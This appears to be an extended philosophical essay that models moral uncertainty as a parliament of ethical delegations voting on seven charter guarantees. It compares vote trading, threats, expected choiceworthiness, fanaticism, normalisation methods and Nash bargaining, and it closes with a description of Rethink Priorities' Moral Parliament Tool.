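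Miller shows in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* that, under majority rule, a deal that beats the sincere result usually can't be the end of the bargaining. He considers yes-or-no bills on which each voter's opinion doesn't depend on what happens to the other bills. The only outcome that could defeat every other outcome in a direct contest is the result of a sincere vote, which takes the majority's side on each bill. If some coalition can defeat that result, every outcome can be defeated, so a different coalition can always undo the latest deal.

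Under a two-thirds rule deals are harder to undo, so this theorem doesn't apply directly. In the balanced profile, there is no other charter that 67 delegates would all strictly prefer to the one with six guarantees. However, the perfectionists and the human-centred delegates could come close to finding one by offering to vote for all three added guarantees if the charter also included human final authority. Both delegations would then break even, instead of losing 2 and 3 points. The sufficientarians would gain 3 points instead of 2. The suffering-focused and rights-based delegates would still gain 6 and 4, so they would be indifferent between the two charters. The total utilitarians would go from a gain of 1 to a loss of 2.

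Whether the balanced parliament adopts six guarantees or all seven depends on the 30 rights-based delegates, who are indifferent between the two. Human final authority would have 45 votes without them and 75 with them. The six-guarantee deal relies on indifferent delegates to lend their votes, but they could also lend them to a deal for all seven. Even a slight preference among the rights-based delegates could decide the outcome, but the illustrative scores are too coarse to show one.

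### Trades and threats

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, presents moral trade as the most likely route to a near-best future. If most people want something like a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all other reachable galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they want. Very advanced AI could also remove some current obstacles to such trades by making contracts unbreakable and negotiations almost free.

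Threats could spoil this. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whereas a person who turns down an ordinary trade is no worse off than before the offer.

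One case in the utilitarian-heavy profile is harder to classify. Digital-mind standing passes there with 71 votes, 17 of them from the suffering-focused delegates. Those delegates also want the suffering ban, which cannot pass without the 50 total utilitarians. Digital-mind standing is the only guarantee for which the total utilitarians need the suffering-focused delegates' votes, so those delegates announce that they will withhold them unless the total utilitarians support the ban.

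| Outcome | T | N |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote sincerely, and digital-mind standing passes | +2 | +1 |
| T gives in, and both guarantees pass | +1 | +6 |
| N withholds its votes, and neither passes | 0 | 0 |

The suffering-focused delegates could describe this as a trade. Nobody is entitled to their votes, and the total utilitarians would be better off agreeing than if neither guarantee had passed. Small parties in real parliaments often do the same, and few people call it extortion.

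But the suffering-focused delegates are offering only what they would have done anyway, since they want digital-mind standing and would vote for it if the ban had never come up. The proposal leaves the total utilitarians worse off than a sincere vote would, and better off only compared with an empty charter. If the sincere vote is the right baseline, the proposal is a threat. The sincere vote seems the better baseline in a moral parliament, because it reflects what each theory recommends, while no theory recommends an empty charter. That choice still needs an argument. Ord notes that trade between people has a natural default, which is what they would do without a deal, and that moral uncertainty has no equivalent.

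Two further considerations favour the total utilitarians. One is that the suffering-focused delegates would lose a point by carrying out their threat, and they can't pretend otherwise. Ord worries about counterfactual trust between real people, because Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway. A person might even start eating meat in the hope that someone would pay him to stop. The delegates in one person's head can't bluff, since she knows what each theory recommends.

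The total utilitarians might also find the votes elsewhere. The sufficientarians and perfectionists are indifferent to digital-mind standing, and their combined 20 votes would raise its total to 74 without N. The perfectionists dislike the ban, so they would benefit from helping. But the sufficientarians like the ban and would rather see the threat succeed, and without their votes digital-mind standing gets only 62.

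### A plain threat, and how to resist it

The human-centred delegates could undermine the six-guarantee deal in the balanced profile by threatening to vote against the material minimum, which they normally support, unless the sufficientarians stop supporting digital-mind standing. The material minimum normally passes with 70 votes, but without the 20 human-centred votes it would get 50 and fail. The human-centred delegates would then lose 1 point and the sufficientarians 5.

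If the sufficientarians give in, digital-mind standing falls back to 55 votes and the suffering ban probably fails too. The sufficientarians lose at most the 2 points they had gained from the deal, so giving in looks sensible. The human-centred delegates avoid a loss of up to 3 points, and they have offered only to refrain from something that would have hurt them too.

The threat is weak because nobody in the human-centred delegation would want to carry it out. If the sufficientarians refuse, the human-centred delegates can either back down or lose another point for no benefit. Refusal should therefore work against delegates who reconsider at the last moment, though it would not work against people who had irrevocably committed themselves in advance.

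The four partners can also defend themselves, without guessing what the other side will do, by adding the material minimum to their bundle. The rights-based delegates' 20 votes then replace the 20 human-centred ones, and it passes with 70 as before. The rights-based delegates lose 1 point from the material minimum, but the enlarged bundle is still worth 3 points to them. They would have to vote against their own judgement, so a delegation that refuses to trade on principle may leave its partners exposed to threats.

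The sufficientarians are an obvious target for extortion because they have put half their points on one guarantee. To trade well, delegates have to tell each other what they care about most, and an extortionist can use the same information to decide what to threaten. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Executed threats would be worse still, because on views that give much more weight to bad things than to good ones, even a small share of resources spent on them could cancel most of the value of the future.

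Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of ways to decide between moral outlooks, asks whether such outlooks should be free to extort one another and, if not, how to formally forbid it. One possible rule for this parliament would let delegates lend votes to guarantees they don't support but forbid them to withhold votes from guarantees they do support. This would allow the six-guarantee deal but rule out both the threat against the material minimum and the suffering-focused delegates' tactic in the utilitarian-heavy profile.

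It would not catch everything. In the balanced profile, the suffering-focused and rights-based delegates could threaten to give 30 votes to human final authority unless the total utilitarians did as they asked. Those votes would be enough to pass it. The total utilitarians would lose 3 points and the delegates making the threat would lose nothing, so they could carry it out more easily than the human-centred delegates could carry out theirs. But if they lent the same 30 votes because the human-centred delegates had offered them something, that would be an innocent trade. A rule about votes can't separate the two cases, because they differ only in the delegates' reasons for voting.

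### Bargaining as if a lottery would decide

For some disagreements, finding a better proposal helps more than trading votes. Newberry and Ord designed their preferred voting method, proportional chances voting, to encourage this search. Delegates bargain as if a lottery weighted by votes would decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

In the balanced profile, the suffering ban would win 25 of the 80 votes cast, so the delegates would give it about a 31% chance of passing. This gives its opponents a reason to negotiate. They could propose a narrower text that forbids knowingly creating a life of extreme suffering when the same purpose could be achieved without it. This version would permit the unpredictable accidents that worry total utilitarians, medical research with no alternative, and great achievements that cannot be separated from pain. Suppose the suffering-focused delegates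 score it at 4, the sufficientarians at 1, and everyone else at 0.

| Delegation | A 31% chance of the full ban | The narrow ban for certain |
|---|---|---|
| N | +1.6 | +4 |
| S | +0.3 | +1 |
| T, V and H | −0.3 | 0 |
| K | 0 | 0 |

All 80 delegates who would have voted prefer the narrow ban to the lottery. If they all vote for the ban, it passes even under the two-thirds rule. Rethink Priorities calls an option like this a compromise, meaning that it is nobody's favourite but both sides prefer it to fighting for their own.

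The narrow ban passes in this example only because of the false belief. If the 55 opponents knew that the parliament would really use the two-thirds rule, they would be certain of defeating the full ban. They would then gain nothing from the narrow one, so they would abstain and it would fail with 25 votes. Newberry and Ord accept that members of a real parliament would eventually see through the deception, so real groups would need a real lottery to have the same incentive. If their negotiations then failed, they would face a 31% chance of a permanent ban that 55 of the 100 delegates oppose.

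The narrow text would also help the suffering-focused delegates in the human-centred profile, where the rights-based delegates outbid them. The human-centred delegates lose nothing from it, so it can go in the same bundle as human final authority and the right to leave. The sufficientarians gain a point, nobody else in that deal loses one, and the suffering-focused delegates get 4 of the 5 points they wanted. Rewriting their demand helps them more than bargaining harder for the original would.

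Delegates might compromise on human final authority by dividing territory. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, by MacAskill, describes a deal of this kind, in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians expand to distant galaxies. The charter could give humans the final say only within the solar system. The human-centred delegates would keep most of what they care about, and the total utilitarians, who expect most future welfare to arise elsewhere, might drop their objection. If they also voted for the guarantee, their 25 votes would bring its total to 70 in the balanced profile. MacAskill warns that such deals become harder once several groups each want as much of the universe as they can get. A human-centred delegate who also wanted humans to own the distant galaxies would not accept the solar system as a substitute.

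### When everybody trades

Every deal so far benefits the delegates who make it. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) shows that a series of such deals can still leave everyone worse off, because each one may harm people outside it.

In an invented example, three delegations, A, B and C, are equally large, and any two of them can pass a proposal. Each has two favourite proposals that nobody else supports, so all six fail in a sincere vote. A and B agree to pass one of A's favourites and one of B's. Each gains 2 points from its own proposal and loses 1 from its partner's, while C loses 2 points on each proposal. Then A makes the same kind of deal with C, and so does B.

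| Deal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| Between A and C | +1 | −4 | +1 |
| Between B and C | −4 | +1 | +1 |
| All three deals | **−2** | **−2** | **−2** |

No delegation can avoid a loss by refusing to trade. If A stays out, B and C still make their deal, and A loses 4 points instead of 2. All three would do better by agreeing not to trade, but any two could then gain by breaking the agreement. Riker and Brams conclude that occasional trading is probably good for a legislature and systematic trading may be harmful. They cite E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of how the United States wrote its tariffs, in which legislators meant to protect a few deserving industries and ended up protecting so many that the policy no longer made sense.

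Bundling the whole charter into one vote prevents vote trading from making everyone worse off, because 67 delegates have to prefer the charter to the alternative. Everyone could still end up worse off if the parliament approves one small bundle after another, or if later parliaments keep adding permanent guarantees. Even a single vote doesn't protect those left out of a deal, such as the perfectionists and the human-centred delegates, who lose from the six-guarantee one.

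Research since then has mostly been discouraging. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2021) reviews the literature and finds that trading votes is typically inefficient, whether people exchange them for other votes or buy them. It finds more promise in systems that let each voter move her own votes from one decision to another. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) models a committee, usually of 11 people, in which two members may exchange votes on two issues without knowing each other's preferences. An exchange changes the result only if the partner would have voted the other way and that one vote is decisive. In most of the situations Jones considers, trading reduces the group's total welfare because it overrides the majority.

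These findings apply better to real groups than to one person's parliament. Members of a real group can hide or exaggerate their preferences, while the person who imagines the delegates knows all the scores and can see which trades would matter. Jones also measures welfare by adding up everyone's gains and losses, which can't be done with the delegations' stakes points.

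## Whether strength of conviction should count

In the balanced profile, the ten suffering-focused delegates put half their stakes points on the suffering ban, but it still gets only 25 votes. How much they care makes no difference in a sincere vote, and it helps them in a vote trade only if they can find partners. Two other methods build strength of conviction into the rule. One averages the theories' scores, weighted by credence. The other picks the charter that divides the gains fairly among the delegations, as bargainers acting in good faith might. In the balanced profile, the charter can have three guarantees or seven, depending on the method.

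### Averaging the scores

Averaging is the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, under which Kira would probably order the curry. If leaving a guarantee out of the charter scores zero, the rule favours every guarantee with a positive result. For the suffering ban in the balanced profile, taking the delegations in the order T, N, K, S, V and H, the calculation is:

0.25 × (−1) + 0.10 × 5 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × (−1) + 0.20 × (−1) = 0.10

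The 55 delegates who oppose the ban together subtract 0.55. The suffering-focused delegates add 0.50 and the sufficientarians add 0.15, so the total slightly favors the ban.

| Guarantee | Balanced | Utilitarian-heavy | Human-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | 1.25 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| Material minimum | 0.90 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| Mental integrity | 1.50 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Suffering ban | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
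| Right to leave | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Digital-mind standing | 0.40 | 1.03 | −0.25 |
| Human final authority | 0.20 | −0.95 | 1.15 |

All seven guarantees have positive averages in the balanced profile. Human final authority has a negative average in the utilitarian-heavy profile, as do the suffering ban and digital-mind standing in the human-centred one. The right to leave has a positive average in every profile, although it never gets more than 40 votes. Delegates who are indifferent to it count as zeros in the average, but under the two-thirds rule their abstentions have the same effect as votes against.

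Averaging helps the suffering ban most. The ban would need a suffering-focused credence of 61% to pass a sincere vote, but anything above about 8% gives it a positive average if the other credences keep their proportions.

MacAskill and colleagues defend averaging by analogy with uncertainty about facts, where the standard advice is to weigh each outcome by its probability. Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt the analogy. In a casino every outcome has a value in dollars, but moral theories may have no common unit of value. Some versions of deontology only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, while some versions of utilitarianism only rank outcomes as better or worse. They also think a morally uncertain person should look for the best compromise between her theories, which may not be the option with the highest expected value.

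### When a small credence decides everything

Suppose the suffering-focused scores were all ten times larger, because the worst suffering mattered far more than anything else in the charter. Human survival would then score −30 with that delegation, and its average would fall from 1.25 to −1.45. The suffering ban's average would rise from 0.10 to 4.60. Credences and vote counts would stay the same, since every score keeps its sign, but a theory with 10% credence would now keep human survival out of the charter. A theory with 1% credence could do the same if its scores were about 57 times their original size.

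Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a robot in a burning building. The robot can either save one collapsed person it can see or break down a door that has a 50% chance of having four people behind it. It has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, under which the door scores −1 and the visible person −2. It has 1% credence in a deontological theory, under which abandoning someone in plain view is dreadful, so the door scores −10,000 and the visible person −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 for the door and −11.98 for the visible person, so the robot follows the deontological theory and saves the visible person, despite its 99% credence in the utilitarian theory.

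They formally define a rule as fanatical at a given level, say 5%, if for any set of theories and options, one could add new theories that dictate the final ranking with a combined credence of at most 5%. They prove that averaging is fanatical at every level, however low.

They propose two replacements. One is a trimmed average, which discards the most extreme scores at each end, up to a fixed share of the credence. If we trim 10% from each end in the balanced profile, the suffering-focused score for human survival is discarded, however large it is, and survival keeps a positive average. But the same delegation's +5 for the suffering ban is discarded too, and the ban's average turns negative. Trimming can discard a score simply because it reflects an unusually strong conviction. It also protects against inflated scores only up to the threshold. With 11% credence, the suffering-focused delegates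 would escape the trimming and could again sway the average by inflating their scores.

The median is safer, since no theory with less than half the credence can dominate it in this way. For a yes-or-no choice, however, using the median amounts to a majority vote. A guarantee has a positive median if more than half the delegates give it a positive score, regardless of the size of the scores, so in the balanced profile digital-mind standing would pass along with the three guarantees that pass when delegates vote sincerely. A theory with more than half the credence also decides everything, whatever is at stake for the others, and in the utilitarian-heavy profile the total utilitarians are one seat short of that. Szabo and colleagues admit that this may be a serious drawback of avoiding fanaticism with the median, and suspect that a moderate amount of trimming is best.

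Fanaticism may not always be a mistake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who is almost certain of consequentialism but refuses to kill a person for a slightly greater good, because she has a lingering suspicion that killing is seriously wrong. Many people would find her caution sensible. They also describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but devotes nearly all her time and money to them in case they do, because about 10<sup>19</sup> are alive at any time. Her behaviour seems much less sensible, though the reasoning is similar. Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any rule that avoids it must sometimes require turning down an arbitrarily large increase in a prize because of a tiny reduction in the chance of winning it.

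### Putting theories on one scale

The ten-point budget stops any delegation from multiplying its scores. Whether this is the right way to stop it depends on how one should compare moral theories.

Economists have long had the same trouble comparing the strength of different people's preferences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, who has preferences about coffee and tea, and Bob, who has preferences about beer and vodka. Their preferences alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's choice matters twice as much to her as Bob's does to him. Each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit, like degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit.

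One remedy is to stretch or shrink every theory's scale until the gap between the best and worst options is the same for all of them. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls this max-min normalisation. The ten-point budget does this for the charter if the value of a charter is the sum of its guarantees' scores. Each of the seven guarantees can be in or out, so there are 128 possible charters, including the empty one. A delegation's best charter contains everything it likes, and its worst contains everything it dislikes. The gap between the two is the sum of the delegation's scores with the minus signs ignored, which is always ten.

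The article on statistical normalization argues for equalising variance instead, because that most plausibly gives every theory an equal say. Variance measures how widely a theory's scores are spread around their average across all 128 charters, not only the best and the worst. Under the ten-point budget, delegations that concentrate their points have a larger variance: 9 for the suffering-focused delegation, 7.5 for the sufficientarians, 7 for the rights-based delegates and 5 for the other three. Equalising the variances would shrink the suffering-focused scores by about a quarter relative to the total utilitarian ones, so the +5 for the suffering ban would become about +3.7. The sufficientarian and rights-based scores would shrink a little less. In the balanced profile, six of the seven averages would stay positive, but the suffering ban's would fall from 0.10 to −0.05. Whether to ban the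 creation of lives of extreme suffering therefore depends on which of these two respectable ways of treating theories equally we use.

Equalising variance can still produce compromises that some kinds of voting miss. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* reports a simulation in which an agent can redirect a runaway trolley, push a large man into its path or do nothing. The agent divides its credence between utilitarianism, which counts all harms, and a deontological theory, which counts only the harms the agent causes and treats pushing as worse than redirecting. Under one voting scheme, the theory with slightly more credence completely determined the outcome, so the agent always pushed the man or did nothing. The agent redirected the trolley when the theories' scores had equal variance, as long as the two credences were fairly similar.

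Both remedies depend on which options one includes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is unsure whether animals count morally.

| Proposal | If all sentient animals count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that harms people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
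| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the two views equal credence and scales their scores to equal ranges. Among the top three proposals, eradicating the disease wins. Adding the rat experiments stretches the range of the all-animals view from 10 points to 70, so the differences between its scores for the other proposals shrink to a seventh of their former size after scaling. The cash transfers then win, even though the rat experiments had no chance of being funded. Abdullah could avoid this by excluding any proposal that is worse than some alternative on one view and no better on the other before he measures the ranges.

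The charter's scores would also change if we measured them against every choice on which a theory has an opinion, not just the seven guarantees. A delegation that thought all seven trivial would then have tiny scores for all of them, instead of the full ten points. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds that irrelevant options and lying about scores can affect the result of any method of this kind, unless it makes one theory a dictator. Lying would be a problem only if the method were used by real groups.

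A theory that only ranks the guarantees has no scores to rescale. MacAskill has suggested a weighted Borda count for such theories, in which an option earns points for each alternative it beats. Tarsney (2019) objects in *Normative uncertainty and social choice* that this seems to implicitly turn rankings into numerical scales. If the rights-based delegates know only that mental integrity comes first and the right to leave second, a Borda count would treat the gap as one step, though their theory doesn't fix its size.

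### Multiplying the gains

Bargaining theory needs no common scale. In the version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine, which adapts a solution by the mathematician John Nash, a person chooses the charter that maximises this product:

product, over all theories, of (the theory's total for the charter − its total for the fallback)<sup>credence</sup>

A theory's total for a charter is the sum of its scores for the guarantees in it, and its fallback is its score for what happens if bargaining fails. A charter is eligible only if it leaves no theory below its fallback. Each theory's gain over its fallback is raised to the power of the theory's credence, which gives likelier theories more influence, and the results are multiplied together. Multiplying favours an even spread of gains. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, gains of 4 and 4 beat gains of 2 and 6 because their product is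 16 rather than 12, although both pairs add up to 8.

Nash showed that, when parties have equal weight, his bargaining solution is the only one that meets four conditions. Rescaling one party's scores does not change the result. No alternative is better for one party without being worse for another. Parties in identical positions do equally well. Removing an option that would not have won does not change the result.

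If the fallback is no charter at all, every delegation starts from zero. In the balanced profile, the charter with all seven guarantees then has the largest product of all 128. The total utilitarians get 2 points from it, the suffering-focused delegates 4, the rights-based delegates 8, the sufficientarians 10, the perfectionists 2 and the human-centred delegates 4, so the product is:

2<sup>0.25</sup> × 4<sup>0.10</sup> × 8<sup>0.20</sup> × 10<sup>0.15</sup> × 2<sup>0.10</sup> × 4<sup>0.20</sup> ≈ 4.14

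The runner-up, which omits the right to leave, scores 3.86. The three guarantees that pass a sincere vote are ineligible on their own because they leave the suffering-focused delegates at −2. The six-guarantee charter from the vote trade is eligible, but it gives the perfectionists nothing, so its product is zero.

Multiplying the suffering-focused scores by ten would multiply every charter's product by about 1.26, so the ranking would not change. Credence still matters. In the utilitarian-heavy profile, the winning charter omits human final authority and the right to leave. That raises the total utilitarians' score from 2 to 5, while the perfectionists and the human-centred delegates get only 1 point each.

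Under this method, a theory with little credence can't dominate by inflating its scores, but it can block a charter. If someone had 1% credence in a theory that opposed all seven guarantees, no charter would be eligible, because that theory would lose from every charter. Greaves points out in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that a theory indifferent to everything causes a different problem. Its gain is always zero, so every product is zero and the method recommends almost nothing. Most people probably have a little credence in the view that nothing matters morally, and it would be strange if that stopped them from choosing a charter.

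### The fallback decides the charter

The theories in one person's head have no natural fallback, so she has to choose one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including doing nothing, assigning every theory its worst available result, and following one theory chosen by lottery. The table applies these to the balanced profile and adds the result of a sincere vote.

| Fallback | T | N | K | S | V | H | Result of bargaining |
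|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All seven guarantees |
| Each delegation's worst charter | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −3 | All seven guarantees |
| A lottery, weighted by credence, for the right to write the charter | 2.9 | −0.2 | 5.4 | 6.35 | 2.5 | 3.4 | No single charter satisfies everyone |
| The three guarantees that pass sincerely | 4 | −2 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 | Those three, with nothing added |

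The lottery figures assume that the winner would leave out any guarantee she is indifferent to. With that lottery as the fallback, any charter acceptable to both the total utilitarians and the human-centred delegates must guarantee human survival and omit the suffering ban, and the suffering-focused delegates would prefer the lottery to such a charter.

With the three popular guarantees as the fallback, no other charter leaves every delegation at least as well off. The total utilitarians and the human-centred delegates both like those three and dislike the suffering ban, so dropping any of the three or adding the ban would have to be offset by something else. But whatever one of them gains from digital-mind standing or human final authority, the other loses, and adopting both would leave the total utilitarians a point worse off. Neither would object to the right to leave, but it would leave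 the perfectionists a point worse off.

A lottery could avoid this problem. The charter could add digital-mind standing and the right to leave, then add human final authority with a probability of two thirds. On average, the total utilitarians and the human-centred delegates would neither gain nor lose, and the other four delegations would gain. But few people would want to settle a permanent question by chance. Rewriting a guarantee is more promising. If human final authority applied only within the solar system, and the total utilitarians no longer objected to it, the charter could add digital-mind standing as well.

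The choice of starting point, no charter or the sincere result, is therefore a choice between seven guarantees and three. Neither starting point is neutral. Starting from no charter gives every delegation a veto over the whole document, including guarantees that 90 delegates support. Starting from the sincere result treats the two-thirds rule as already legitimate and leaves the suffering-focused delegates at −2 before bargaining begins. Anyone who thought the sincere vote was the right baseline for telling threats from trades has a reason to use it here too, and fair bargaining would then add nothing.

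Kaczmarek and colleagues model their fallback on a marketplace. Each theory gets a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in it, and if no deal is possible, that share is spent as the theory recommends. Jane, for example, has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Without a deal, half her savings would go to a fertility charity and half to contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both theories rank buying malaria nets above that outcome, so Jane should spend all her savings on nets.

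A guarantee can't be divided among theories, so a charter would need their proposal for indivisible choices, which gives each theory a lottery ticket. This produces the lottery fallback in the table. They admit that the proposal has an awkward consequence. If someone has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and no deal is available, she would push him with a probability of 10%. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also offer a version without real randomness, in which she does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select.

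Real groups could try to make the fallback worse for each other. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which concerns agents who compromise without negotiating, discusses a "threat point" at which each side has chosen its fallback action to strengthen its bargaining position. Bargaining from there can lead to a worse outcome than if everyone had pursued their own aims. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to approximate the agreements that the people affected would reach. They also measure each party's gain from what it would have without cooperation, and they require deals to be free of coercion. Even so, that baseline favours those who can look after themselves. An animal or digital mind that someone else owns has no alternative to an agreement except whatever its owner decides.

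The result also depends on how many decisions the bargainers take together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the case of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She splits her credence equally between utilitarianism, which gives much more weight to the donation, and common-sense morality, which gives much more weight to the killing. If she treats the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk, so she follows each theory on the choice to which it gives more weight.

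The effect on the charter is larger. If the fallback is to have no charter, a parliament that bargains over all seven guarantees together would adopt them all, but one that bargains over them one at a time would adopt only mental integrity, because somebody would veto each of the others. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should consider together whatever she can decide together. Nobody can plan the rest of her life in a single decision, but Jenny can easily compare four combinations, and a parliament could compare 128 charters. This rule seems right for a document whose parts people mean to adopt at the same time, but it doesn't explain why the agenda should contain these seven guarantees and not twenty.

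Many people who are unsure whether to help poor people or animals want to divide their donations. The Nash solution seems to support this, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that it rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one cause just as highly. Largely because of this and the problem about combining decisions, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one form of averaging in a 2019 draft of their paper. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

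### How people judge compromises

Averaging and bargaining can also produce different charters. In the human-centred profile, averaging leaves out the suffering ban and digital-mind standing, so the suffering-focused delegates end up at −2. If the fallback is having no charter, the Nash bargaining solution keeps all seven guarantees, and every delegation gains.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which kind of answer people prefer. They asked participants in the United States to imagine that a health department wanted their views on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. A proposal might reduce the cost of a medical visit, the wait for an appointment or the journey to it, or lengthen people's lives. In one example, a proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another saved each group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger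 sum (203 against 153), while the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

Participants chose the "best compromise" in 18 scenarios where one proposal had the largest sum and another had the largest product. Some saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart where the proposal with the largest sum covered the most area, one where the proposal with the largest product filled the most volume, or both charts. Each condition had 216 answers.

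| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum | Chose the remaining proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) |
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) |

The preference for the product was strongest among people who saw only the chart designed to suit the sum, so the charts probably didn't create that preference. Participants also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty, and to a rule that helps the worst-off group as much as possible. The answers from people who saw no chart are less reliable. In other scenarios, where the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42% of people who saw no chart chose it, compared with 64% to 76% of those who saw one.

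The two rules agree most of the time. Moore and colleagues had to search 19,657 scenarios to find 162 in which the rules differed. The rules differed in about 17% of cases when outcomes were drawn at random from 1 to 101, but in only about 1.5% of a large set of everyday moral dilemmas.

These results give some support to the idea that a compromise should offer everybody something. They are less useful for deciding which charter to adopt, because every proposal in the experiment helped every group at least slightly, whereas six of the seven guarantees make at least one delegation worse off by its own standards. The experiment also fixed the fallback in advance, so its results can't be used to choose between starting from no charter and starting from the three popular guarantees.

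The participants were also judging fairness between groups of people. If a health programme gives one group nothing, the patients in that group could reasonably complain. If the delegates for suffering-focused ethics get nothing and the theory is false, nobody has a similar complaint. If the theory is true, the complaint belongs to the beings who suffer, not to the theory. The evidence is therefore more relevant to a charter negotiated by real groups than to one person's moral uncertainty, where the main reason to give each theory something is that it might be right.

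## How Rethink Priorities' tool handles the same questions

In the balanced profile, the charter can have three guarantees or seven, depending on the method used. Donors who divide money among causes face a similar problem. In July 2024 Rethink Priorities released its Moral Parliament Tool, which lets donors fill a parliament with moral views, give it a list of charitable projects and compare the results of different methods. Its five ready-made parliaments all allocate resources, and none considers permanent guarantees. But users can load their own options, so in principle they could enter the seven guarantees.

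### From worldviews to scores

The tool represents each moral view as a "worldview" with five features. Four of them cover what matters: which creatures count, whether those alive now count differently from those who will exist later, whether adding good things matters as much as preventing bad ones, and how much weight to give pleasure and pain, flourishing, or justice and equity. A worldview usually gives each item a weight between 0 (no importance) and 1 (full importance). The fifth feature is its attitude to risk. In Rethink Priorities' example, a hedonist in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham gives full weight to pleasure and pain and none to flourishing. A welfarist weights the two equally and values animals much less, because the designers presume that animals can't flourish in the relevant sense.

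Each project has an entry for the same features, written as shares. For example, 90% of its benefits might go to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. It also has a scale, which is how much value it would probably create if it succeeded and one fully valued everything it did. Its risk settings give the chances that it does nothing, does far better than expected or backfires. Leaving risk aside, the tool calculates how much a worldview values a project as follows:

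score = scale × product, over all features, of (sum of each share × the worldview's weight for it)

*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, describes a later version of the tool for healthcare and gives every number needed to follow the arithmetic. Its libertarian has a weight of 1 for autonomy and 0.2 for general wellbeing. A mask mandate scores −0.2 on autonomy and 1.2 on wellbeing, so its score for the feature that combines them is (−0.2 × 1) + (1.2 × 0.2) = 0.04. Multiplying this by its scores for the other five features gives the mandate a total of 0.016. A vaccination campaign, which leaves people free to refuse, gets 0.206, about 13 times as much. The mandate's total would have been negative if its scores had been −0.3 on autonomy and 1.3 on wellbeing.

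The user then assigns delegates to each worldview in proportion to her credence in it and picks a method. In some methods the delegates vote, some combine the scores directly, and others give each worldview part of the budget.

### One parliament and six methods

Rethink Priorities ran the tool on a parliament based, like the utilitarian-heavy profile, on the 2019 survey of effective altruists. Many of the non-utilitarian delegates were egalitarians, whom the designers used to represent effective altruists focused on the treatment of animals.

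The parliament considered nine invented projects. Three would help people alive today by treating tuberculosis, giving cash or promoting fair treatment. Three would help animals, including farmed shrimp and chickens. The last three would reduce the risk of global catastrophes from pandemics, AI and, for the "Cassandra Fund", existential threats in general.

| Method | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
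| My Favorite Theory | Follows the worldview with the highest credence | Mainly catastrophic risks |
| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness | Picks the highest average score, weighted by credence | Shrimp and AI |
| Ranked choice voting | Repeatedly eliminates the project with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes | Shrimp only |
| Approval voting | Picks the allocation that the most delegates find good enough | A broad mix, with little for standard global health projects |
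| Moral Marketplace | Lets each worldview spend its own share of the budget | The widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | Starts from the Marketplace result and looks for changes that benefit everyone | Much the same as the Marketplace |

The delegates and projects were the same throughout, so the method alone accounts for the differences. Some of the variety comes from assuming that each extra dollar given to a project does less good than the one before, but the same general pattern appeared without that assumption. The run is weaker evidence about what effective altruists should fund, because the designers spent many hours discussing the numbers and found it hard to agree, and they say there are other plausible ways to represent many of the worldviews and projects.

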